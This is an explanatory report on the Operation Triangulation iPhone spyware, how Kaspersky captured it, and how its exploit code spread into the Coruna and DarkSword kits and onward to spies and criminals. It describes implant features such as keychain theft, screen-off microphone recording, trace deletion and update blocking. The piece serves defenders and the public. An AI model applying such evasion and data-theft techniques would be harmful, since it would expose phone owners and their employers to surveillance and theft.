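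Blocking the two regions did not end the problem either. littlelailo found that the last bypass on Google's list, for iOS 17, again goes through the graphics coprocessor and also works against the stricter system that Apple now uses instead of PPL on newer chips. An employer can check which version of iOS a phone is running but has no practical way to check whether the chip contains another feature like this one.

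## What the implant collected and how Kaspersky found it

TriangleDB, the implant at the end of the Triangulation chain, collected a phone's files, passwords, messages and location for the attackers, and recorded sound from the room around it. Kaspersky's researchers obtained a copy by letting the attackers reinfect their colleagues' phones and tampering with the traffic in transit. Nearly everything known about the implant and the exploit chain comes from Kaspersky, which also sells the product that detected the attack.

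### An implant that ran only in memory

TriangleDB ran only in the phone's working memory, so after each restart the attackers had to send a new message and run the whole chain again. Securelist's first report attributes this to iOS restrictions, which probably left the attackers no way to make the implant start up with the phone. If nobody restarted the phone, the implant removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period.

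While it ran, the implant regularly sent the attackers' server a short status message giving the phone's identifiers, the implant's version number and whether the phone was set to download and install updates automatically. The server replied with commands. Securelist counted 24, for copying, changing and deleting files, stopping running programs, copying stored passwords, reporting the phone's location and loading extra modules.

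The developers used database terms to name these commands. They called a folder a table, a file a record and a stored password a row, which is why Kaspersky put "DB" in the implant's name. If the developers meant these terms to hide what the commands did, the terms hid little, because the programming language they used keeps function names readable in the finished program.

One command made the implant watch a folder and upload any file whose name matched a pattern. The operators could restrict these uploads to Wi-Fi, presumably to keep large transfers off the owner's mobile data bill. In an office, though, that setting sent the stolen files over a network the employer could monitor.

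### What the attackers took

The implant did much of its collecting through modules, small programs that it also ran only in memory. The modules saved their results in a temporary folder, and the implant uploaded them from there. Securelist found six file name patterns in the upload commands and matched four to types of data: location, app databases, microphone recordings and passwords. It could not identify the other two, so the list of what the attackers took is incomplete.

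The implant waited for the owner to unlock the phone, then copied the passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates from the keychain, the encrypted store where an iPhone keeps them. The attackers also had a separate module that did the same thing, based largely on code from a public project. Kaspersky's researchers could not work out why the attackers needed both. For an employer, the keychain may be the most damaging loss, because some of its entries could give access to company systems.

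Other modules collected data from apps. Many iPhone apps keep their data in small databases in a common format called SQLite. The attackers wrote one program that could query any of these databases, then gave each module its own queries. They took text messages and data from WhatsApp and Telegram this way.

One module collected data on which apps the owner used. Another copied the results of the iPhone's own analysis of the owner's photographs, which groups faces and recognises writing. These results included the estimated age and sex of the people shown, any names attached to them and any text in the image. The attackers could therefore receive the writing on a photographed whiteboard as searchable text, in a file far smaller than the picture. *A matter of triangulation*, the announcement of the attack by the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2023), also lists photos from messaging apps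 among the stolen data.

The implant could report the phone's coordinates, altitude, speed and direction of travel. A separate module recorded which mobile network cell the phone was using, which gives a rough position when there is no satellite signal. The module got this information by impersonating an Apple component that already had permission to access it.

The microphone module was called "msu3h", and Kaspersky's researchers believe "3h" stands for its default recording time of three hours. The module compressed and encrypted the sound, then stored it for upload. The implant requested access to the camera, the address book and Bluetooth, but its own code used none of them. Other modules may have used them, though Securelist describes none that used the camera.

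### When the recording stopped

The microphone module worked only when the battery was more than 10 per cent charged. The operators could set it to stop recording when the screen came on. It could also stop when somebody was capturing the phone's system logs, as a researcher might do over a cable, and it stopped if storage ran short. It logged the reason each time. By default, the implant's location command worked only while the screen was off, but an operator could override this.

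An iPhone shows a small coloured dot while the microphone is on and an arrow while something is using its location. The user can't see either warning when the screen is off, which is probably why the implant checked the screen's state. This made it well suited to eavesdropping on meetings, because a phone lying unused on a conference table meets all the conditions for recording.

The operators also took care to remove traces of the attack. According to Securelist, their first commands to a newly infected phone fetched crash logs and a database that could contain the Apple account behind the malicious message. The operators then deleted these files from the phone. The Binary Validator had already removed traces once, before the implant arrived.

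The attackers' code altered a settings file so that attempts to update iOS failed with an error message. This kept the phone on a version they could break into again after a restart, but the owner could notice the error.

### From strange traffic to infected phones

In early 2023, Kaspersky's monitoring system flagged unusual traffic from iPhones and iPads on the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. The system, a product called KUMA, gathers records from across an organisation's network and looks for anomalies in them. The first infected phones the company knew about belonged to staff at its Moscow headquarters, so the researchers could collect them at the office.

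Kaspersky's researchers started with recordings of the phones' traffic. Securelist describes a recurring sequence. A phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded what could have been an attachment. It exchanged data for less than a minute with a server whose name began with "backuprabbit", then had a longer session with one of five others, which had names like "unlimitedteacup". The activity stopped when the phone restarted. The connections were encrypted, so the researchers could see when the phones connected to these servers and how much data they sent, but not what was in it.

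Kaspersky next tried to copy the phones' entire storage and search it. This failed because the available forensic software relied on publicly known exploits, which did not work on newer chips running iOS 15 or 16. Kaspersky therefore could not read everything on the phones in its possession, although the attackers could.

Eugene Kaspersky blamed Apple for this, calling iOS a "black box" in which spyware can hide for years. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because Apple's restrictions limit what security software can do on an iPhone, but the failed copying supports him. But the restrictions also helped his researchers. They are probably why the implant could not survive a restart, and each time the attackers reinfected a phone, the researchers had another chance to detect the attack.

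Since they couldn't copy the phones in full, the researchers made iTunes backups, which contain some of the user's files and some of the system's databases. They assumed that the attackers were listening through the phones' microphones and reading the staff's email and chat messages. To keep their work secret, they arranged meetings in person and put the phones in airplane mode, or sometimes in Faraday bags, which block radio signals. Any company that finds spyware on its managers' phones can likewise no longer safely use its normal channels to organise the response.

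Kaspersky's researchers read the backups with the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free forensic tool that Amnesty International first released. It combines the dates of files and folders with dated entries from the phone's databases in a single timeline. The researchers first checked the iMessage attachment folders, where Citizen Lab had found the FORCEDENTRY exploit in 2021. They found no exploit there and no malicious program anywhere else in the backups.

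Kaspersky's researchers knew from the Wi-Fi recordings when the suspicious connections had occurred. They searched the phone timelines for events that recurred around those times and found a system program called BackupAgent using the network. Apple had retired BackupAgent years earlier, so it should not have been running. The attackers had deleted the message, the attachment and the crash logs, but not the phone's record of how much data each program used.

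Once the researchers knew what to look for, they noticed a second trace. A folder for message attachments had changed shortly before BackupAgent appeared (about 20 seconds before, in the log from 13 September 2022). The folder was empty, most likely because an attachment had arrived and somebody had deleted it.

### How the researchers captured the attack

The traces showed which phones the attackers had infected, but the researchers still had no copy of the exploit or the implant. They first tried to catch the message as it arrived. They set up a spare Mac mini with a script from Google's Project Zero that records incoming iMessages, and asked several of the targeted colleagues to log in to it with their Apple accounts. Network monitoring soon showed that the attackers had infected one of these colleagues' phones again, but the Mac had recorded nothing. The researchers still don't know why.

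Their second plan was to intercept traffic between the phones and the attackers' servers. They took several iPhones that the attackers had infected before and routed all their traffic through their own server over a virtual private network (VPN). They also installed a certificate on the phones that let this server impersonate any website. The server could then decrypt the traffic, read or change it, and encrypt it again before passing it on. A chat bot alerted the team whenever one of the phones became infected.

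This let the researchers read traffic on the attackers' connections, but not iMessage traffic, because Apple's services accept only Apple's own certificates. They then worked through the infection chain, roughly one reinfection at a time.

Kaspersky's researchers first caught the JavaScript Validator, the script that drew the yellow triangle. It added its own layer of encryption inside the ordinary web encryption. Each time it ran, it generated a random secret key that never left the phone's memory, so the researchers could not decrypt the traffic just by recording it. They therefore changed the script on its way to the phone so that it used a key they had chosen. At the next infection they could read the replies, which contained the WebKit exploit, the second kernel exploit and the Binary Validator.

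The Binary Validator then gave them a clue about the original message. Its instructions for deleting traces searched the phone's message database for attachments in the .watchface format, so the researchers knew what kind of file they were after. To get hold of one, they studied how iMessage delivers attachments:

1. The sender's device encrypts the file with a random key and uploads it to iCloud, Apple's online storage.
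2. It sends the recipient a link to the file, together with the key, which it encrypts so that only the recipient's device can read it.
3. The recipient's phone downloads the file and decrypts it.

The researchers found that they could intercept the download from iCloud, which was an exception to Apple's rule about certificates. This gave them the encrypted file but not the key, which reached the phone but was deleted by the exploit, along with the other evidence, as soon as it had run. So they changed a few bytes of the file in transit. The phone could not complete the download, the exploit never ran, and the key stayed in the message database. They backed up the phone, took the key from the backup and decrypted the intercepted file, which was the start of the attack chain but almost the last part they obtained.

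The researchers used two more similar tricks to get the implant and its modules. To get the implant, they disabled the Binary Validator's encryption so that it sent its messages in readable form, and had their own server encrypt them with a key they controlled. To get the modules, they replaced the attackers' public key inside the implant with their own. The implant then encrypted its messages for the researchers, who read them and encrypted them again for the attackers. The program that made these changes grew from 30 lines to about 400.

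The attackers' checks for research devices did not stop Kaspersky's method, because the phones were real targets' own phones. The Binary Validator sent the attackers a list of the phone's network interfaces, which should have included the VPN, but many ordinary employees use one. The method depended on the attackers coming back repeatedly and on colleagues being willing to have their phones infected again. Collecting the chain took about half a year.

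### The checking tool and its limits

Kaspersky released a free tool called triangle_check on 2 June 2023, a day after it announced the attack. Its researchers had written the first version for their own use, to check backups quickly for BackupAgent. Someone who suspects an infection backs up the phone to a computer and runs the tool on the backup. Securelist's *In search of the Triangulation* lists three possible results. "DETECTED" means the tool found specific evidence of infection, and "SUSPICION" means it found a combination of weaker signs. Otherwise, it reports no traces.

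Securelist considers data use by BackupAgent the most reliable sign of infection. (A similarly named program, BackupAgent2, is legitimate.) The weaker signs count only if several occur within a few minutes. They include a changed but empty attachment folder, traffic from the process that displays web pages, and changes to certain settings files, including one whose name suggests that it manages the location icon at the top of the screen. The signs in network traffic are, in order, contact with iMessage, a download of about 242 kilobytes from iCloud, and connections to the attackers' servers in which the phone sends out a lot of data.

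A failed update is even weaker evidence, because it can have innocent causes and an infected phone doesn't always fail to update. One reader told Securelist that the tool had reported "DETECTED" for an iPhone that had updated to iOS 16.5 without trouble. That may be because a phone set up from an older phone's data also inherits the older phone's traces. Still, a company that manages its staff's phones can easily see which ones keep failing to update and ask why.

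Securelist says that these signs reliably identify an infected phone, despite the attackers' efforts to clean up. That is a fair claim about positive results, but it is harder to know how many infections the tool misses, because the researchers worked out the signs from phones they already knew were infected. If the attackers cleaned some phones more thoroughly, those phones would pass. A clean result also applies only to this operation, and the attackers could read the published list of signs too. Commercial spyware scanners for phones have similar limits.

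An infected phone was also hard to clean. Restarting it removed the implant, but updates stayed blocked, so the attackers could break in again. When Kaspersky announced the attack, the only remedy it had found was to reset the phone to factory settings, install the latest iOS and set everything up from scratch, which meant losing the user's data.

### Who was infected, and for how long

Kaspersky has never given an exact number of victims. Its founder wrote in June 2023 that the spyware had infected "several dozen iPhones of senior employees", in both middle and top management. Kaspersky's *Connecting the Dots* (2023), a press release from that October, says that the victims also included researchers and were based in Russia, Europe, and the Middle East, Turkey and Africa region. IT-Online's *Kaspersky warns that Coruna is part of Operation Triangulation cyberespionage* (2026) still refers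 only to dozens of employees.

The company was not the only target. Eugene Kaspersky was confident from the start that it was not the main one, though he gave no evidence at the time. By October, its researchers had confirmed that some of the people outside the company who contacted them were also victims. The press release does not give the victims' number or identities.

According to the June announcement, the attack did not affect the company's business or its customers' data. That may be true, but the announcement does not cover what the attackers could have learned from months or years of access to managers' conversations, messages and passwords, and outsiders cannot check that.

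The oldest traces the researchers found date from 2019. Backups made it possible to find them, because transferring data to a new iPhone also copies the old phone's records with their original dates. A backup made in 2023 can therefore contain evidence of an infection on a phone the owner replaced long before. The attackers may have started earlier. Some modules contained separate code for versions of iOS before 8.0, which were in wide use before 2015, and the keychain code could handle formats going back to iOS 4. This indicates that parts of the code were old, but developers reuse old code, so it does not show when the attacks on Kaspersky began.

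The attacks on Kaspersky's staff therefore went unnoticed for at least three years, and possibly four, although few organisations were better placed to notice them. The company had a separate, monitored network for mobile devices and employed people whose job was to find zero-days, some of whom may have been carrying infected phones. The first warning came from connections on that network, and the researchers found the evidence on the phones only by using the times of those connections. When they searched the backups without those times, they found nothing.

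Kaspersky's network monitoring also had a large gap, because it could catch the attackers only when an infected phone used the company's network. In the published log from September 2022, BackupAgent received about 730 kilobytes and sent about 290. The phone logged all of it as mobile data, which a sensor on the office Wi-Fi could not have recorded. A company whose staff keep their phones on mobile data would have had no warning from this kind of monitoring.

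## How the exploit code spread to other spies and to criminals

The exploit code behind Operation Triangulation stayed in use after Kaspersky exposed the attack in June 2023. In March 2026, Google and iVerify, a company that sells phone-scanning software, disclosed an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna. Kaspersky identified one of Coruna's exploits as an updated version of one that the Triangulation attackers had used on Kaspersky's staff. By that time, a suspected Russian spy group and a group of thieves operating from China had used the kit. That month, a copy of a second kit, DarkSword, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, which made it available to anyone.

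### What Coruna contained

An exploit kit is a set of exploits with software that picks the right ones for each device. Google counted 23 exploits in the Coruna kit, which form five full chains and cover every version from iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. SecurityWeek reported that iVerify found the kit independently and gave the same figures.

Five of the exploits give an attacker a foothold in the browser, five get round pointer authentication, two escape the browser's sandbox, six attack the kernel and five bypass PPL. The browser exploits cover successive iOS versions without a gap, with one working up to iOS 15.1.1, the next starting at 15.2, and so on up to 17.2.1. Whoever maintained the kit kept finding new browser exploits after Apple blocked the old ones.

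An attack with Coruna starts when the phone loads a web page. A script checks that the device is a real iPhone and works out its model and version of iOS. If the phone is in Lockdown Mode or the owner is browsing privately, the script stops. Otherwise it runs the matching browser exploit and downloads encrypted packages for that chip and version. The kernel exploit creates objects in the kernel that give access to its memory. A later component, the launcher, reuses these objects to access that memory without exploiting the kernel again. The launcher then deletes traces of the attack and starts the implant.

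### From a spyware customer to cryptocurrency thieves

Google first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance vendor was using it. Google names neither the vendor nor the customer. The browser exploit Google recovered used a flaw that Apple had fixed more than a year earlier.

That summer, Google found the same code on many Ukrainian websites, including those of shops, local services and sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, had broken into these sites and added an invisible frame that loaded the kit. This is known as a watering-hole attack, because the attacker waits at a place the targets already visit. The group sent the exploits only to certain iPhone users in one area.

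At the end of 2025, the kit appeared on a large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. The operators, a group that Google calls UNC6691, wanted money and attacked iPhone users wherever they were. Some pages urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. On one site, the group mistakenly put up the debug version of the kit, which contained the developers' own names, and that is how Google learned the kit was called Coruna.

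The thieves seem to have attached their own spyware to someone else's exploits. The exploits contain detailed notes in native English, while the spyware's log messages are in Chinese, and Google suspects that a language model wrote some of the spyware's comments. The spyware searched the phone owner's notes for phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, read QR codes in saved pictures, and had modules for 18 wallet apps. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* calls the attack the first observed case of a criminal group exploiting phones on a mass scale with tools that a state probably built.

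Apple had fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw them used in Coruna, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA still ordered federal agencies to patch three of them. Google could not establish how the kit passed from one group to the next, but thinks there is an active market in second-hand exploits.

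### How closely Coruna is related to Triangulation

Coruna includes exploits for the kernel flaw and the hardware bypass that the Triangulation attackers used. That alone is weak evidence of shared code, because the details of both had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky's researchers therefore compared the code, which they could do because some of the web addresses that Google published were still serving the kit. They downloaded and decrypted all its components, and concluded that one of the five kernel exploits they found was the Triangulation exploit with many small changes.

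Some of these changes serve no purpose in that exploit. It checks for iOS 17.2, released in December 2023, and for the A17 and M3 chips, which came out that autumn. Apple had fixed the flaws the exploit relies on before any of these were released, so it could not work on them. Kaspersky's explanation is that all five kernel exploits share the same source code, the text that programmers write and then compile into a finished program. The developers added the checks for their newer exploits, and the checks ended up in the old one when they compiled it again.

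Another check looks for the fourth beta of iOS 16.5, which Kaspersky says was the first version to stop the exploit. Apple's notices list the kernel fix under iOS 16.5.1, so updated phones may have been safe from this exploit slightly before that release.

The leftover checks are good evidence that Coruna's developers had the source code of the Triangulation exploit. Someone who had captured only the finished program, as Kaspersky did, could have copied or altered it, but would have found it very hard to rebuild as part of a larger framework. The developers also kept working after Kaspersky exposed the operation, because two of the other kernel exploits were made later. Kaspersky found similar code elsewhere in the kit, which makes it less likely that somebody assembled the kit from unrelated pieces.

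Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Kaspersky's post describes the similarities without reproducing the code. Google says only that the two operations used the same flaws, and Kaspersky only "assumes" that Coruna is an updated version of the framework behind Triangulation.

It is less certain that the same people wrote both, because source code can be sold or stolen. The operator who used the exploits against Kaspersky's staff may not have written any of the code, since a contractor may write exploits for several governments. Kaspersky does not name the operator.

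### The American contractor and the Russian broker

The claim that Coruna came from the United States rests on private assessments and anonymous sources. iVerify sees similarities to earlier frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government, and its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further, listing the kit as "Built by the United States". The most specific account is a TechCrunch article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former employees of L3Harris, a US military contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew Trenchant's iPhone tools, which makes their account more credible, but neither gave their name. The notes in the code are in English, which is consistent with their account but also with many others.

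A court case has established that exploits from Trenchant reached a Russian broker, but not that Coruna was among them. Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams signed contracts with the broker, which paid him in cryptocurrency and promised further payments for follow-on support. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and Zero Day, a security news site, reports that he must also pay $10 million in restitution.

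The Department of Justice did not name the employer or the buyer. CyberScoop identifies the employer as Trenchant. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury said the broker had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name (quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*).

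Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* reports that Williams recognised that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and that he kept selling afterwards. The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company put Williams in charge of finding the leak and fired one of his subordinates, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

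It is unclear whether this case is connected to Coruna. The dates fit, since Williams's sales ran from 2022 to 2025, according to the State Department's account in SecurityWeek, and a suspected Russian group had Coruna by the summer of 2025. But court documents do not specify what he stole. He sold eight components, far fewer than Coruna's 23 exploits and the framework around them, and his lawyer said that he sold only the products he thought least likely to do harm. Neither point rules out a link, because a component might contain several exploits and a defence lawyer has reason to play down the harm. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, a commentary on the article about L3Harris, notes that it remains unclear how the Coruna kit leaked.

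Russia's security service, the FSB, blames the US National Security Agency for the attack on Kaspersky. That accusation would be more plausible if Trenchant wrote both Coruna and the Triangulation exploit, but it would not be proven. Trenchant also sells to US allies, so several governments could have been behind the attack.

### DarkSword

DarkSword works on a much narrower range of iPhones than Coruna, only those running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), published on 18 March, lists six flaws that DarkSword exploits. An attack on any one phone uses five of them, because two are alternative ways into the browser for different versions of iOS. The attacker first takes over the browser's JavaScript engine and bypasses pointer authentication, then moves into the process that draws Safari's graphics, then into a media playback service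 with wider permissions, and finally into the kernel.

DarkSword is written entirely in JavaScript, including the spyware. A script needs no approval from Apple, so the developers saved a great deal of work by not having to bypass PPL or its successor, as the Triangulation attackers had to do with PPL. Azad's earlier question about which attacks PPL would really stop seems more apt now, because DarkSword's users could take a phone's messages and passwords without defeating PPL.

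Google saw several groups use DarkSword from November 2025. One attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used it in Turkey and Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, put it on Ukrainian websites. One version of the spyware could record sound and take screenshots. The version used in Ukraine copied as much data as it could, including the keychain, and did not keep running.

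Some of these users did not understand what they had bought. The group behind the Saudi attacks ran a loader that at one point sent every phone the exploit for iOS 18.6, whichever iOS version the phone had. In the Ukrainian version, a Russian comment next to one setting translates as "if uid is still needed, just install it". The kit's developer is not publicly known. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) describes the kit as probably government designed, but Google does not name a developer.

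Within a week of Google's disclosure, a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub. TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* quotes iVerify's co-founder, Matthias Frielingsdorf, calling the leaked files "way too easy to repurpose". His company, which sells protection against such attacks, estimated that about 270 million devices were vulnerable, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*. The figure is not a count of phones attacked. The leak has also helped defenders. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, point out that researchers almost never get to read the full source code of a working kit.

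Criminals soon used the leaked code. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* describes a variant of DarkSword that began infecting an iPhone when an advert loaded as its owner scrolled through Instagram. The same person later tapped a link that delivered another version, apparently from a different group. Both groups seem to have been after cryptocurrency.

Attackers also reached phones through ordinary online shops. An operation called DeadTag bought an expired web domain that had belonged to a shopping analytics service. Some shops' pages still loaded a script from that address, so DeadTag could run its own script in their customers' browsers and sell the traffic. Some visitors were sent to a fake trading site, where a hidden page checked for iPhones running a vulnerable version of iOS and attacked them with DarkSword. A separate group bought traffic from DeadTag and used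 both DarkSword and Coruna. DeadTag had re-registered more than 660 expired domains, and the sites that loaded its code received an estimated 135 million visits a month. Nobody has reported how many phones it infected.

### Web pages and old software

Both kits need the phone to load a web page or an advert, so neither can infect it with just an unseen message, the way the Triangulation attackers did. iVerify and the researchers at Jamf, Pazukhin and Avraham, call the kits one-click, but the Instagram user had not tapped anything when the first infection began. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by whether they can reach a chosen person. Someone who knows only an engineer's phone number can send a link and hope the engineer opens it, or try to place the kit on a site or in an advert that the engineer will see. The Triangulation attackers could infect a chosen phone without relying on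 luck or the owner's cooperation.

The kits also depend on phones running old software. Apple had fixed all the flaws Coruna uses before Google saw the kit. Attackers used three of DarkSword's six flaws before Apple had fixed them, but the two kernel flaws already had fixes. In the attacks Google observed, an up-to-date phone would therefore have stopped the chain before the attacker controlled the device. Apple fixed the last of the six in iOS 26.3. It also released updates for iOS 15 and 16 on 11 March 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global*, and told owners that phones with current software were already protected.

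### Who can now attack an employee

Getting a full iPhone exploit chain used to require a state's budget or a vendor willing to sell one. Now a thief who can set up a website can use one for free against phones running outdated software. The known thieves have mostly looked for cryptocurrency, and there is no public case of them using these kits to steal an AI lab's secrets. But DarkSword also copies the passwords and other login details in the phone's keychain. If these include logins for the victim's employer, the thief can use or sell them.

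Junior staff are also at risk, because a malicious advert infects whoever loads it. ANSSI's cases of spyware in strategic industries involved executives whom the attackers had chosen as targets, but every DarkSword or Coruna infection that iVerify detected at a company involved an employee at or below the level of managing director.

The spread of exploit code makes it more valuable for a lab to update phones promptly than Triangulation alone would suggest. Updates could not have stopped the Triangulation attackers, but they do stop attackers who have only a leaked kit. The weak point is the personal phone an employee uses for work email, because the lab may be unable to update it. Delaying updates is also riskier than it used to be. Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they can combine with newly discovered flaws, so they no longer have to build each attack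 from scratch.

The spread of the kits also makes it harder to tell who infected a phone and why. A security team that found the Triangulation exploit on an engineer's phone in 2022 could have assumed that a well-funded spy had targeted that engineer. A team that finds Coruna or DarkSword today may be dealing with a foreign intelligence service or with a thief who doesn't know where the engineer works.

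## Russia's accusation against the NSA and Apple, and its iPhone bans

On 1 June 2023, the day Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said that US intelligence agencies had infected several thousand iPhones and that Apple was cooperating with them. TASS's *FSB uncovers US intelligence operation via malware on Apple mobile phones* reproduces most of the announcement. The FSB offered no technical evidence for the number of phones, the identity of the spies or Apple's alleged cooperation. Russian ministries and state companies banned iPhones from official work that summer, although the Kremlin had already begun in March to tell officials to give them up.

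### Several thousand phones

The FSB said it and the Federal Protective Service, which guards the Kremlin, had noticed anomalies on Russia's telecommunications networks that affected only Apple users. Some of the infected phones had ordinary Russian numbers. Others had foreign numbers, or SIM cards registered to embassies and diplomatic missions in Russia, including those of NATO members, former Soviet states, Israel, Syria and China.

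No embassy confirmed this at the time. According to Reuters' *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies*, Israeli officials declined to comment, and Chinese, Syrian and NATO representatives had no immediate response. Kaspersky couldn't confirm it either. Igor Kuznetsov, one of its researchers, told Reuters that the company had investigated only its own network, where it had found several dozen infected phones.

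The FSB's figure is still plausible, because the FSB was in a better position to count than Kaspersky. Kaspersky could detect an infected phone only on its office Wi-Fi. The FSB can obtain records from Russian mobile operators, and these can show every phone that contacted the attackers' servers over their networks. The announcement's attention to SIM cards suggests that the FSB counted this way. But such a count could be too high, because the attackers checked each phone that contacted their servers and could decide not to install the implant. The FSB did not explain its method.

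### Who ran the operation

Turton and Rudnitsky (2023) noted in *U.S. intelligence hacked thousands of iPhones belonging to Russians and diplomats* that the FSB did not say which US agency was responsible. The FSB named the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, only as Apple's partner. Later accounts often omit this distinction. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), an entry in the American think tank's list of cyber operations, records that Russia attributes the case to the NSA.

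The FSB and Kaspersky were probably describing the same campaign. According to The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023), a Kaspersky spokeswoman first said the company could not tell whether the two cases were connected. An hour later, she added that Russia's computer security agency had publicly said the indicators of compromise were the same. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that investigators use to identify an attack. Ivan Kwiatkowski, a senior researcher at Kaspersky, also wrote that the two cases were related.

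This match is not necessarily independent confirmation, because the Russian authorities may have taken the indicators from Kaspersky's report. Kuznetsov told Reuters that Kaspersky had sent its findings to Russia's computer emergency response team earlier that day, and CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation* reports that the team's alert cited Kaspersky. Even if the authorities had found the same servers themselves, that would show only that the victims had the same attacker.

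Kaspersky has not named the attacker. "It's very hard to attribute anything to anyone," Kuznetsov said. The company would have had reason to keep quiet whatever it believed. The US government already called it a security threat, so blaming the NSA would have made it look like it was speaking for the FSB, while openly doubting the FSB could have been dangerous for a company based in Moscow. In June 2026 a Kaspersky expert described the 2023 attack in an FSB video, according to The Moscow Times (2026). His appearance makes the company look closer to the FSB but is not evidence of who was behind the attack. The NSA declined to comment in 2023, but a spy agency has reason to do that whether or not it is guilty.

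Oleg Shakirov, a Russian expert on cyber policy, calls accusations like the FSB's "quasi-attribution" because they are somewhat specific but lack technical detail. His other example, quoted by The Record, is the FSB's claim, made that April, that the United States and NATO were using Ukraine to launch cyberattacks on Russia. He told CyberScoop that the FSB was under no pressure to show the public more evidence, because its own belief was enough to justify restrictions on iPhones. He also thought this case would be remarkable if the United States was involved, since Russia seldom backs up its accusations about American hacking. Here, a competent company had at least documented a real attack in detail.

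The later reports linking Coruna to a US contractor make the accusation more credible, but they rest largely on anonymous sources, and the contractor also sells to US allies. The NSA and its partners also have an obvious motive. In *Has America been hacking the phones of Kremlin officials?*, a commentary on a similar FSB claim from 2026, the Russia scholar Mark Galeotti argues that they would surely want to hack officials' phones if they could, because running agents inside Russia is so hard. On the public evidence, the most likely culprit is the United States or a close ally, though not necessarily the NSA.

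### Whether Apple helped

The English translations leave it unclear whether the FSB accused Apple of creating the flaws. In TASS's version, the malware exploited vulnerabilities "in the manufacturer's software", which could just mean ordinary mistakes. The vulnerabilities were "set by the manufacturer" in Interfax's *Russia's FSB says it uncovered U.S. security services' operation involving Apple devices* and "provided by the manufacturer" in CyberScoop's version, and both phrases imply intent. In all three versions, the FSB also accuses Apple of close cooperation with US intelligence, and in TASS's and Interfax's it adds that Apple gives US intelligence wide opportunities for surveillance. Reuters noted that the FSB had provided no evidence that Apple cooperated with the spying or knew about it.

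Apple told The Record that it had never worked with a government to put a backdoor into its products, and never would. Read literally, this denial would not cover telling an agency about a test feature that Apple had built for its own use. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, dismissed the denial. He argued that a big technology company that says it doesn't cooperate with intelligence agencies is either lying or about to go bust, which would be grounds for rejecting any such denial from Apple, even a true one.

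The best technical argument for the FSB's accusation is that the attackers knew about the hidden chip registers. Kaspersky did not describe these registers publicly until December 2023, six months after the FSB made the accusation. The attackers could have learned of them from Apple, but equally through experiment, a leak or stolen documents.

Other details of the attack suggest that Apple did not cooperate. In January 2023, more than four months before Kaspersky went public, Apple fixed the font flaw that let the attackers in, which shut them out of updated phones. An engineer who didn't know about a secret arrangement could have made that fix, but the attackers' extra work is harder to explain. Apple controls which code an iPhone will run, so with its full help they could have installed an approved implant that survived a restart. Instead, they needed four flaws and had to break in again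 each time the phone restarted. This is strong evidence against the broad cooperation that the FSB alleged, but weaker evidence against a secret hint from someone at the company.

US agencies also have a record of attacking Apple's products without its help. Top-secret documents described in The Intercept's *The CIA Campaign to Steal Apple’s Secrets* (2015) show that researchers working with the CIA spent years trying to break the security of iPhones and iPads. They compared methods at a secret annual meeting called the Jamboree, first held a year before the iPhone came out. The documents are too old to settle what happened in Triangulation, but they show that American spies have wanted access to iPhones and had to work for it. SecurityWeek's *Apple Denies Helping US Government Hack Russian iPhones* reports that Apple helps US law enforcement in some cases but has resisted demands to build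 backdoors into its encryption.

### What Russia banned

The Kremlin's restrictions began before the FSB's announcement. In March 2023 Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the presidential administration, told officials at a seminar to change their phones by 1 April, according to Daily Sabah's *'It's all over'*, which cites unnamed sources in the newspaper Kommersant. The order covered the departments for domestic policy, public projects, the State Council and IT, according to The Moscow Times (2023). These departments were involved in preparing Vladimir Putin's 2024 re-election campaign, and the Kremlin feared Western spying.

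The FSB's long-standing worry about iPhones is enough to explain the instruction, though the timing might suggest that Russian security services already knew about the attack.

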